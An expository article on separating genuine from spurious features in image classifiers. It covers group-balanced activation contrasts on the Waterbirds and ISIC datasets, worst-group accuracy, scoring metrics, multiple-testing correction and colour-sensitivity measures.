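# Telling genuine from spurious features in image models by comparing activations across groups of images

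## What are genuine and spurious features, and what is a group of images?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. If the object in those examples usually appears with a certain colour or background, a network can often reach the right label by responding to that instead of the object. A spurious correlation is such a link between a label and something that merely accompanies it. Known cases include classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector that relied on markers specific to each hospital's X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026) describe both cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They complain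 that researchers use different terms for much the same failure, including "shortcut learning", the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues) and several terms from robust optimisation, and mostly cite work that shares their terminology.

### Activations, units and features

A network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. An activation is the number that a unit produces for a given image. A unit is anything whose activation can be read as a single number: a neuron, a channel (one filter applied across the whole image), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a few active components out of many. A feature is a property of images that a unit, or a direction in the space of all activations, responds to. If a unit's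 activation is high for images with a lot of blue and low for other images, its feature is blueness.

Much of the research concerns the next-to-last layer. In ResNet-50, a standard network for this kind of work, that layer gives 2,048 activations per image. For each label, the final layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The model's answer is the label with the highest score. A feature can therefore be present in the next-to-last layer but have little effect on the answer if its weights are small.

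Ordinary training adjusts all the weights to minimise the average loss on the n training images, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ grows as the network's output f(xᵢ) for image xᵢ departs from the label yᵢ. This is called empirical risk minimisation. Every image counts equally in the sum, and no term depends on how the network reached its answer. A rule that uses only the background, and is right on 95% of the training images, removes most of the error.

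### Genuine and spurious, relative to a task

A confound is a property, such as colour or background, that occurs with the intended object in the data but isn't part of what defines it. A genuine feature, called a "core feature" in many papers, responds to the intended object regardless of the confound. A spurious feature responds to the confound, and predicts the label only because the confound and the label occur together in the data.

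In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) formalise the distinction by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. The distribution of the core part, given the label, is the same in the training and test data, while that of the spurious part changes. For example, when handwritten digits are printed in colours that mostly match the digit, shape is core and colour is spurious. Under this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to a particular label and to new data in which its link to that label fails.

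The same feature can be genuine for one task and spurious for another, even when the network and its activations are identical. Suppose most fire engines in a collection of photographs are red. A unit that responds to redness carries a spurious feature if the task is to recognise fire engines, because colour is a confound, but a genuine feature if the task is to recognise red objects. For the second task, a unit that responds to ladders and hoses carries a spurious feature, because ladders predict red in these photographs.

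In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) swapped the task and the confound using pictures of birds pasted onto land or water. When the task was to name the kind of bird, and 95% of the training birds had the matching background, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the confound, the figure was 77.4%. The bird misled the network about as badly as the background had, which counts against the common suggestion that networks simply have a bias towards backgrounds. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) make the practical point in *Interpretations are Useful* that what counts as the right reason for an answer depends entirely on the person who deploys the model.

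A confound can also be part of the object itself. *ModelDiff* (2022) compares bird classifiers trained from random weights with classifiers first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. Some of the landbirds are yellow, and the classifiers trained from random weights had learned to use that colour. Adding a yellow patch to an image made them on average 9% more confident in "landbird", while the ImageNet-trained ones became 2% less confident. So a unit that responds to the bird's own pixels may still represent a spurious feature.

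### Groups, in two datasets

A group is the set of images that share the same label and the same confound value. For example, two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Majority groups are those in which the label and confound are paired in the usual way, and the rest are minority groups. Sorting images this way makes it possible to compare a unit's activations when the confound changes but the object stays the same, or the reverse.

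In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to control the confound between bird type and background. They cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then pasted each bird onto either a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is divided equally between the two backgrounds, so the background doesn't predict the label.

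The second dataset, photographs of skin lesions published by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), has an unplanned confound. Many of the photographs of benign lesions also show a large coloured patch on the skin nearby. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes them as colour calibration charts and reports finding them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

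Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, used both datasets, with these numbers of images:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |
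| ISIC | benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | malignant, patch | 0 | 821 |

The ISIC training set has no malignant lesions with patches, so Le and colleagues made that test group by inserting patches into pictures of malignant lesions. The two confounds also differ in how well they predict the label. In the Waterbirds training set, either background nearly determines the label. In the ISIC training set, every image with a patch is benign, but so are 80% of the images without one. A network therefore has to use something other than the patch to identify any malignant lesion.

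Waterbirds itself contains errors. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some of the background scenes already contained birds, and that some landbirds are labeled "waterbird" because of similarities between species names. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern towhee, the Western meadowlark and the Western wood pewee under "water", though none of them is a waterbird. They may have been included because their names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the waterbird list.

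### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. *HSFM* (2026) writes it as the minimum of Acc_g(f) over all groups, where Acc_g(f) is the accuracy of classifier f on group g.

Accuracy on the worst group can be far below average accuracy. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, and its test accuracy was 88% on average and 63% on the worst group. On ISIC, the figures were 83% and 22%. They also report accuracy on each of the four ISIC groups for a smaller network, ResNet-18. It correctly classified 92% of benign lesions without a patch and 99% of those with one, but only 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% of those with an inserted one.

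An average hides this because it weights each group by its size. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-18 scored 99% on landbirds on land, 78% on landbirds on water, 46% on waterbirds on land and 91% on waterbirds on water. These scores average 84% when weighted by the test counts in the table. Weighted by the training counts, they average 96%, and the 55 waterbirds on land hardly affect the result. A rule that used only the background would score 95% on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, while getting every minority-group image wrong. Sagawa and colleagues weight their averages by the training mix, which is one reason they report an average as high as 97.3% alongside a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Their network had also fitted every training image, including those in the smallest group, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem either.

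Test images often come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlation. Delzer and Bender point out that average accuracy then overestimates how well the model will do elsewhere. ISIC is the extreme case because a test set drawn from the archive contains no malignant lesions with a patch, so the average would exclude the worst group.

Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into malignant ISIC images that their classifier had got right, and it then classified 69.5% of them as benign. They then retrained the classifier on images from which they had digitally removed the patches, so it could not learn to link patches with benign lesions. Inserting patches still reduced the share of malignant lesions it caught from 83.9% to 51.2%. Some of the errors therefore probably come from the strangeness of an inserted patch rather than from the shortcut.

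How wide the gap is depends a good deal on the set-up, which makes single figures hard to compare:

- Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, got 51% on the worst Waterbirds group with ordinary training of the last layer only, where earlier work had published 72.6% for ordinary training of the same kind of network.
- Kirichenko and colleagues saw the figure drop from 74.9% to 24.1% when they raised one training setting, the penalty on large weights, tenfold.
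- After correcting the labels and backgrounds, *MaskTune* reports 80.8%, against the 60% of the original study. Bad data may thus account for part of the original gap, though the training runs differed as well.

Newer models still have the problem, but some do much better. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested two widely used models that match images to text, without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP scored 74.5% on average and 51.3% on the worst group, and SigLIP 2 scored 72.4% and 50.9%. The skewed Waterbirds training set cannot have caused this weakness, so the models must already have had it. *$A^2$* (2026) tested DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels, and reports 90.9% on average and 78.7% on the worst group for a small version, and 98.0% and 94.9% for the largest. Those figures are for crops from the middle of the picture,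 which suit Waterbirds because the birds tend to be there.

### Training without any minority images

If a network never sees a bird on the wrong background, background and bird predict the label equally well in training, and average error gives no reason to prefer the bird. Le and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18, keeping the size of the training set fixed while they varied the share of minority images:

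| Minority share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

The network trained without minority images still correctly classified 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, but Le and colleagues take them as evidence that the network captures core features as well as spurious ones.

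Comparing across a row supports the inference. A network that responded only to the background would give the same outputs whichever bird was on it. On land backgrounds, this network classified 1% of the landbirds as waterbirds, but 22% of the waterbirds. On water backgrounds, it classified 6% of the waterbirds as landbirds, but 34% of the landbirds. Something about the pasted bird therefore affects the output and makes the correct answer more likely.

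That something may not be what makes a bird a waterbird. Size or plumage colour could produce the same numbers, as the yellow landbirds suggest. The network may also have learned about birds before it saw these images, because every network in the study started from ImageNet weights. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet network, left its features untouched and fitted only a new last layer on data with balanced groups. It reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. When they trained a network from random weights on the standard Waterbirds mix, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, with an average of 88.0%. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) also finds that networks with random starting weights are not competitive on Waterbirds. This may be due more to the small dataset, which has under 5,000 training images, than to the confound. On a much larger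 collection of faces, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the starting weights mattered far less.

A network can represent the bird well and still score low on minority images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without any minority images, and it scored 38.4% on the worst group of the ordinary test set. When they showed it the same birds on a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy was 94%, about what a network trained on balanced backgrounds achieves. The network had learned the features needed to tell the birds apart, but the background outweighed them on the ordinary test images.

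## How does a comparison between groups separate an object feature from a colour feature?

In the fire engine example, if few of the other subjects in the photographs are red, a unit with a high activation for most fire engines and a low one for most other subjects may respond to the vehicle or to the colour red. Comparing the majority groups can't show which, because object and colour change together between them. The unit's activations for the two minority groups, fire engines in another colour and red things that are not fire engines, can show which feature it responds to.

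### Four averages and three effects

Let m(o, c) be the unit's mean activation over one group of images. The object value o is 1 for fire engines and 0 for other subjects, and the colour value c is 1 for red and 0 for any other colour. Three numbers summarise how the four means differ:

- The object effect is ½ [(m(1,1) − m(0,1)) + (m(1,0) − m(0,0))]. Each difference in round brackets compares fire engines with other subjects that have the same colour value.
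- The colour effect is ½ [(m(1,1) − m(1,0)) + (m(0,1) − m(0,0))]. Each difference compares red with non-red images of the same kind of subject.
- The interaction is (m(1,1) − m(0,1)) − (m(1,0) − m(0,0)). It measures how much more the object matters among red images than among the others. Swapping the roles of object and colour gives the same number.

The object and colour effects are balanced contrasts. Every group has the same weight in them, whether it holds thousands of images or fifty.

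A more obvious approach is to subtract class averages: the mean activation over all fire engines minus the mean over all other images. To see what this plain class difference measures, take an additive unit, one whose responses to object and colour simply add up: m(o, c) = b + E·o + K·c, where b is a baseline. Its interaction is zero, and E and K are its object and colour effects. If a share p1 of the fire engines is red, their average activation is

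p1 (b + E + K) + (1 − p1)(b + E) = b + E + p1 K.

If a share p0 of the other images is red, their average is b + p0 K. Subtracting gives

plain class difference = object effect + (p1 − p0) × colour effect.

So the colour effect cancels only if red is equally common in both classes. In the Waterbirds training set, with water as the confound, p1 − p0 is 0.95 − 0.05, so the difference between the classes includes 90% of any background effect. In the ISIC training set, 47% of benign lesions and no malignant ones have a coloured patch. An additive unit that responds only to patches would differ between the classes by almost half its patch effect, and could be mistaken for a moderately good detector of benign lesions.

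In the worst case p1 is 1 and p0 is 0, and the comparison includes the confound's full effect. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, put together a set of chest X-rays like this. All 576 patients with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and 576 others had neither. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents on an image model's activations and kept the 120 latents that best separated the two classes. A language model without access to any drain labels then rated each of the 120. It gave 24 of them at least 8 out of 10 for marking a tube, drain, catheter or line. It gave 38 at least 8 for marking any cue other than evidence of the disease, including latents for electrode leads and for text at the edge of the image. These ratings are a model's judgement and the cut-off is arbitrary,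 but between a fifth and a third of the latents that best separated the classes seem to have had nothing to do with the lung.

### Three units that look alike

Suppose that 95% of the fire engines are red and 5% of the other images are. Three units have these mean activations:

| Unit | Red fire engine | Other fire engine | Red, no fire engine | Neither | Plain difference | Object effect | Colour effect | Interaction |
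|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.18 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For unit A, the plain difference is (0.95 × 2.2 + 0.05 × 2.0) − (0.05 × 0.2) = 2.18, where the first bracket is for the fire engines and the second is for the rest. The plain differences for the three units are within 13% of one another, so they do little to tell the units apart. Looking at the photographs with the highest activations wouldn't help much either, since most of them would be red fire engines for all three units. In the balanced contrast, A's object effect is ten times its colour effect, and for B it is the other way round.

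Unit C responds only to red fire engines. Its feature is neither genuine nor spurious, because it doesn't respond to yellow fire engines or to red cars. Its object effect is 2 among red images and 0 among the rest, so the average of 1 doesn't describe either group. A classifier that relied on C would miss yellow fire engines, as would one that relied on colour, but it would not mistake red cars for fire engines.

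The object and colour effects alone don't identify C. A unit with means 2, 1, 1, 0 adds up separate responses to vehicle and colour, and its interaction is 0. A unit with means 2, 2, 2, 0 responds to anything that is red or a fire engine, and its interaction is −2. Both have object and colour effects of 1 and a plain difference of 1.90, exactly like C. (With an interaction I, the formula for the plain difference gains a term ½ (p1 + p0 − 1) I, which is zero here because the two shares add up to 1.)

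Interactions are probably common, partly because many networks replace negative activations with zero. Before that step, a unit that computes 2o + 2c − 2 has means of 2, 0, 0, −2, which is purely additive. After it, the means are 2, 0, 0, 0, and the unit has become C. Whether a unit counts as additive can therefore depend on whether it is read before or after this step. *NeuronTune* (2025), a method for reducing spurious bias, models each neuron as a linear mixture of core and spurious components, but states that real mixtures are typically nonlinear. It adds that a neuron it marks as biased need not represent only spurious attributes. Mixtures like these are a reason to report all four means for any unit that matters, rather than label it "genuine" or "spurious".

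### From images to a ranked list

In practice the comparison takes five steps.

1. Collect images for all four groups. Fel and colleagues used 150 X-rays for each combination of disease and drain. It's also possible to make images that differ in one property only, as they did by placing the same 64 birds on both land and water. If a group is empty, like malignant lesions with a patch in ISIC, the balanced effects have no value without extra images or assumptions.
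2. Run the network on the images, record every unit's activation and average it within each group. A channel produces a number for every position in the image, so this step needs a rule for reducing them to one, such as the mean or the maximum.
3. Compute the three effects and divide them by the within-group spread s, the square root of the average of the four within-group variances. Otherwise the units with the largest activations would fill the top of the list simply because of their scale. The standard deviation over all images is a worse yardstick, because a strong effect inflates it.
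4. Rank the units. A strict score for genuine features is the smaller of the two object differences, the one among red images and the one among non-red images. Before standardising, it is 2.0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The smaller of the two colour differences is 0.2, 2.0 and 0. Unit C heads neither list, and its interaction shows why.
5. Repeat the measurement for the top units on images that played no part in choosing them.

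Ranking units by standardised effect puts sparse-autoencoder latents at a disadvantage, because it favours units that respond to nearly every example of the object. For example, a latent for raised ladders might fire, always with the same strength, on 5% of the fire engines of each colour and on no other image. It is perfectly specific to fire engines, but its object effect is only 0.32 spreads because its activation is zero for most of them.

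The smallest group largely determines how precise the estimates are. If activations have the same standard deviation s in every group, the object and colour effects each have a standard error of (s/2) √(Σ 1/n_g), where n_g is the number of images in group g. For the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, this is about 0.08 s, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, contributes nearly three quarters of the error variance. The 600 balanced X-rays also give about 0.08 s, with an eighth as many images. The interaction, which reveals units like C, has twice the standard error, so measuring it equally precisely takes four times as many images.

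The last step needs fresh images because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed up. With 150 images per group and 2,048 independent units that respond to neither object nor colour, the largest apparent object effect would typically be about 0.3 spreads, but that unit's effect would average zero on new images. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) likewise advise testing a written description of a unit on different images from those used to produce it.

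### Mean difference, Pearson correlation or AUROC

The mean difference is one of several scores for how closely a unit's activation follows a property. Another is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For a property that is either present or absent, it equals the mean difference times √(q(1 − q)), divided by the standard deviation of the activation over all images, where q is the share of images with the property. A third is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random image with the property gives a higher activation than a random image without it. AUROC is 0.5 for a unit whose activation carries no information about the property.

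The next table shows all three for the fire-engine example, assuming that half of the images show fire engines and that activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. "As collected" means that 95% of the fire-engine images and 5% of the other images are red. The balanced figures give all four groups equal weight, and the balanced AUROC is the average of the AUROC for red images and the AUROC for non-red images.

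| Unit | Mean difference, as collected | Mean difference, balanced | Pearson, as collected | Pearson, balanced | AUROC, as collected | AUROC, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.18 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| C | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Under every score, the colour unit B looks almost as good as A on the images as collected, but the two separate once the images are balanced. The choice of images therefore matters far more here than the choice of score.

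The formulas behave differently when a property is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two checks on 18 scores for how well a description fits a unit. In the first, they deleted half of the labels that marked the described property as present. In the second, they doubled the number of these labels by adding them to random images. A usable score should fall in both checks because the labels are worse. Pearson correlation fell for over 99% of real units in both. When labels were missing, the mean difference fell for only 60% of units, and AUROC in the form used here, which they call inverse AUC, fell for 53%.

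Suppose a property occurs in one image in 1,000, and a unit has activation 1 on exactly those images and 0 on all others. If half of the positive labels are deleted, the images still labelled positive all have activation 1, and true negatives outnumber the mislabelled images by nearly 2,000 to one. The mean difference therefore falls only from 1 to 0.9995, and AUROC falls even less, but Pearson correlation drops to 0.71. If the property occurs in half of the images instead, the same deletion lowers the mean difference to 0.67, which is easy to notice. A balanced comparison of four groups is like this second case, so all three scores are reasonable there. Correlation is the safer choice for finding rare properties in a large unbalanced collection.

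Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer, by measuring how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation averaged 0.88, AUROC 0.76 and the mean difference 0.70. The mean difference may have done worse partly because of scale, since their formula does not divide by the spread.

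The choice of images can undo the advantage of a good score. Correlation failed the check with added labels when half of the sample came from the unit's most active images, which is how some well-known studies of language models computed it. Another score, the share of a unit's most active images that fit the description, did not fall for any unit in that check. Anyone who looks only at the most active images is using this score. For unit C, they would see fire engines and conclude that it detects fire engines, but never see the yellow ones that leave it at zero.

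### Chance hits among thousands of units

A 5% significance test falsely flags about one in twenty units that don't respond to the object. ResNet-50's next-to-last layer would give about 102 apparent object units even if none of its 2,048 units responded to the object, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents would give over 1,600. In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated the problem by showing photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without correction for the number of tests, found places in its brain that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all of its weights with random numbers. Across 300 film-review sentences, several of the main axes of variation in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive,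 at the 5% level.

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 2,048 units the threshold becomes 0.000024, which requires an effect of about 0.34 spreads with 150 images per group. The ladder latent, at 0.32, would narrowly miss. This correction limits the chance of even one false hit, which is stricter than most searches need. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the selected units. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the first k units. With q = 0.1, about one in ten of the selected units should be false. The ladder latent would then be selected if one other unit had a smaller p-value.

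The guarantee of Benjamini–Hochberg holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependence, but units in one layer can be correlated in complicated ways. Knockoffs are a way around this. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to sparse-autoencoder latents. The method first generates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the procedure that makes them never uses the labels. A regression then predicts the label from originals and copies together, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Each latent j gets the statistic

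W_j = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its copy|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t is therefore an estimate of how many of those above t got there by chance. The threshold is the smallest t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar tested this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment. He examined the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of the autoencoder's 32,768. At q = 0.1 the procedure kept 129 of the 512, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower.

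Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations. The second conclusion does not follow, because a latent can also fail the test when the sample is too small or when other latents already carry the same information. He also suspects that latents with strongly negative statistics capture spurious relationships, but under this method negative values are expected from any latent without an effect.

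The guarantee holds only if the copies have the same joint distribution as the originals. He drew the copies from a multivariate normal distribution, but latents that are zero most of the time don't follow one, and one of his strongest latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. The 10% figure is therefore best read as a target. The paper includes no test in which the true answer was known, and no image model.

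A larger limitation for telling object from colour is that correction for multiple testing removes only associations due to chance, and in a confounded collection the association between redness and the label "fire engine" isn't due to chance. Unit B would pass Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and, most likely, the knockoff filter, and would pass again on new images from the same source. Enkhbayar claims replication only on data from the same distribution, and notes that association with the label doesn't imply causal importance. The correction therefore has to be used in addition to the balanced contrast. One simple way to combine them is to shuffle the object labels separately within the red images and within the non-red ones, recompute every unit's object effect, and record the largest. After 99 such rounds, a unit whose effect under the original labels exceeds all 99 maxima is significant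 at the 1% level, corrected for the number of units.

Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted copies tests whether training produced an effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that simple classifiers could predict sentiment from every layer of a trained BERT far better than chance, but at every layer the result was statistically indistinguishable from those for 100 copies of the network with random weights. Much of the information was apparently present in the input and survived the random layers. Colour information is likely to survive in the same way in an image network, since even a filter with random weights will usually respond differently to red and to grey. A unit can therefore show a real colour effect that training didn't produce.

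### Mutual information with the label

An association with the label can be real and still come from the confound, so even the strongest associations may not belong to the object. Mutual information, a common measure of strength, is the reduction in uncertainty about the label, in bits, from knowing the feature. Unlike correlation, it also captures nonlinear relationships. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) computed it for kinds of cue in three datasets: film posters with plot summaries, labelled by genre, and two sets of recordings of actors, labelled by emotion. Annotations in each dataset mark the cues as core or spurious.

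Several of the 20 kinds of cue that carried the most information about the label were mostly spurious. In CREMA-D, one of the two acting datasets, surface properties of the picture carried more information about the emotion than small movements of the face. In RAVDESS, the other, facial expressions and surface properties carried about the same amount. Chung and colleagues also compared how far apart the labels lay when they used only core cues or only spurious ones, and found a marginal difference. On one of their two measures, spurious cues sometimes separated the labels as well as core cues or better. These results describe annotated cues rather than unit activations, so they show what a network could learn from such data but not what any unit has learned.

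The fire-engine example leads to the same conclusion for units. Suppose half of the images show fire engines, and 95% of those images and 5% of the others are red, as before. The colour then provides 0.71 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. A feature that detects the shape of a fire engine but is wrong on 10% of the images in each class provides 0.53 bits, so a ranking by mutual information puts the colour first. If the shape detector were wrong on only 5%, the two would tie under mutual information and any other score computed only from the feature's values and the labels. Such a score does not measure how each feature behaves when the colour changes and the object stays, which is what distinguishes the two. With equal numbers of images in the four groups, the colour provides 0 bits about the label, and the shape detector with 10% errors still provides 0.53.

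## Which images should be compared when the confound is colour?

The contrasts described above need red and non-red images of fire engines and of other subjects. There are several ways to obtain them, and each can change something besides colour.

### Photographs sorted by colour

The simplest way to form the groups is to sort existing photographs by whether their subject is red. The images are realistic, but the red and non-red groups may differ in more than colour. For instance, airport fire engines are often yellow or lime green, so the non-red group would probably contain more runways. A unit that responds to runways would then appear to respond to colour.

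In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) used a related method to define a colour-selectivity index from only the image crops that activate a unit most. They averaged up to 100 of these crops and found the main axis along which the colours in the average picture vary. The index is the angle between that axis and the black-to-white axis, divided by 90 degrees. It is 0 if the average picture is grey, and approaches 1 as its pixels differ more in colour than in brightness. In VGG-M, an older network trained on ImageNet, 40% of the units in the first layer were colour selective, 30% in the second, and around 20% in deeper layers.

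This index measures the colours of the images, but the unit may be responding to something else. Vehicle unit A, for example, would probably count as colour selective, because its strongest images nearly all show red fire engines. Rafegas and colleagues also found a ladybird unit in the fifth layer. A high index for such a unit wouldn't show whether the unit would respond to a grey ladybird.

### The same image in colour and greyscale

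Converting each photograph to greyscale tests this directly, because shape, pose and background stay the same. In 2017, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk, in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, did so for two older networks, VGG-19 and AlexNet, with thousands of photographs of everyday objects. They defined a unit's colour sensitivity as

(1/N) Σ [a(i) − a(i′)],

where a(i) is the unit's activation for image i and a(i′) is its activation for the greyscale version. A unit counted as colour sensitive if this value was more than two standard deviations from zero, taking the standard deviation over all units in the same layer. In VGG-19, about 7.1% of the units in every layer passed.

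The threshold probably explains much of this steadiness. If the sensitivities in a layer follow a bell curve around zero, 4.6% of them lie beyond two standard deviations, however much colour matters in that layer. Average sensitivity, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell with depth. The formula also misses some units because positive and negative differences cancel. A unit whose activation is 1 higher in colour for half the images and 1 lower for the other half would score 0.

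Engilberge and colleagues then tested the colour-sensitive units on 100 plain images, each filled with a single hue. Most units had one or two peaks. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to plain yellow, and the photographs that activated it most all showed buses. They describe it as a "yellow bus" unit, specific to both a colour and a class. But if most large yellow objects in the photographs are buses, a unit that responds only to yellow could give the same results. Testing the unit on other yellow objects and on buses of other colours would show whether it responds to buses as well as to yellow.

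Later work often uses a ratio. To calculate the index, *Planckian Jitter* (2022) takes the patches that activate a unit most, divides the unit's summed activations for greyscale versions of them by its summed activations for the colour versions, and subtracts the result from 1. A unit that scores above 0.25 counts as highly colour selective, and one below 0.1 as basically colour-blind. If greyscale has the same effect on the three fire-engine units as any other non-red colour, A scores 1 − 2.0/2.2 = 0.09, B scores 0.91 and C scores 1. The index separates A, the vehicle unit, from B and C, but it can't separate B, which responds to red, from C, which responds only to red fire engines. Separating those two also requires colour and greyscale versions of other red things.

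Converting an image to greyscale also removes colour from the whole picture, including sky and grass, and greyscale images are rare in most training sets. When Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Some of that increase may come from the unfamiliar style of the images rather than the loss of useful colour.

### Coloured digits and shapes

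Researchers can choose the colour of every object in drawn images. In *Deephys*, Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own colour and trained a small network on them. They then reassigned the same ten colours among the digits.

With the training colours, neurons 2 and 34 looked alike because pink 5s activated both most. After the colours were reassigned, neuron 2 still responded most to 5s, while neuron 34 responded most to whichever digit was now pink. Neuron 2's highest activation fell to 71.3% of its earlier maximum, so it may also respond slightly to colour. Neuron 34's fell to 83.5%. Across the layer, colour influenced the units more than shape did.

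Reassigning the colours breaks the old pairing but creates a new one, because every digit still has only one colour. Of the 100 possible combinations, training covers ten and the new set adds at most ten more. These combinations are enough to distinguish neuron 2 from neuron 34, but not to measure how digit and colour interact.

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) drew 440,000 images covering every combination of eight shapes, ten shape colours and eleven background colours. They then used CLIP to match each image to a colour name. When a coloured shape was on a black, white or grey background, CLIP matched the image to the shape's colour 91% of the time. When the shape was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, CLIP matched the image to the background's colour 99.7% of the time.

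Arias and colleagues studied single neurons in CLIP using images of colour words printed in other colours, such as "red" in green letters. They found that some neurons responded to a colour, some to a particular colour word, and some to both. The last kind appeared mainly in shallow layers, which is surprising because units there usually respond to parts of an image too small to contain a whole word. Some of them may respond to fragments of letters. If a neuron responds to the word "red", converting the image to greyscale would leave its activation largely unchanged.

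Simple drawings have no natural texture or shading, and many units hardly respond to them. Arias and colleagues set aside neurons whose highest activation on the word images was less than half their highest on ImageNet. Some colour-sensitive units in Engilberge and colleagues' study also did not respond to any of the plain colours. A unit that stays near zero on drawings could still respond to colour in photographs.

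### Recoloured photographs

Recolouring keeps most of the detail of a photograph. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) made Visual CounterFact, an image set that includes 575 objects, each shown in its usual colour and in an unlikely one, such as a blue strawberry. They chose photographs with white backgrounds, outlined each object with a segmentation model, and changed the hue inside the outline while keeping texture and shading.

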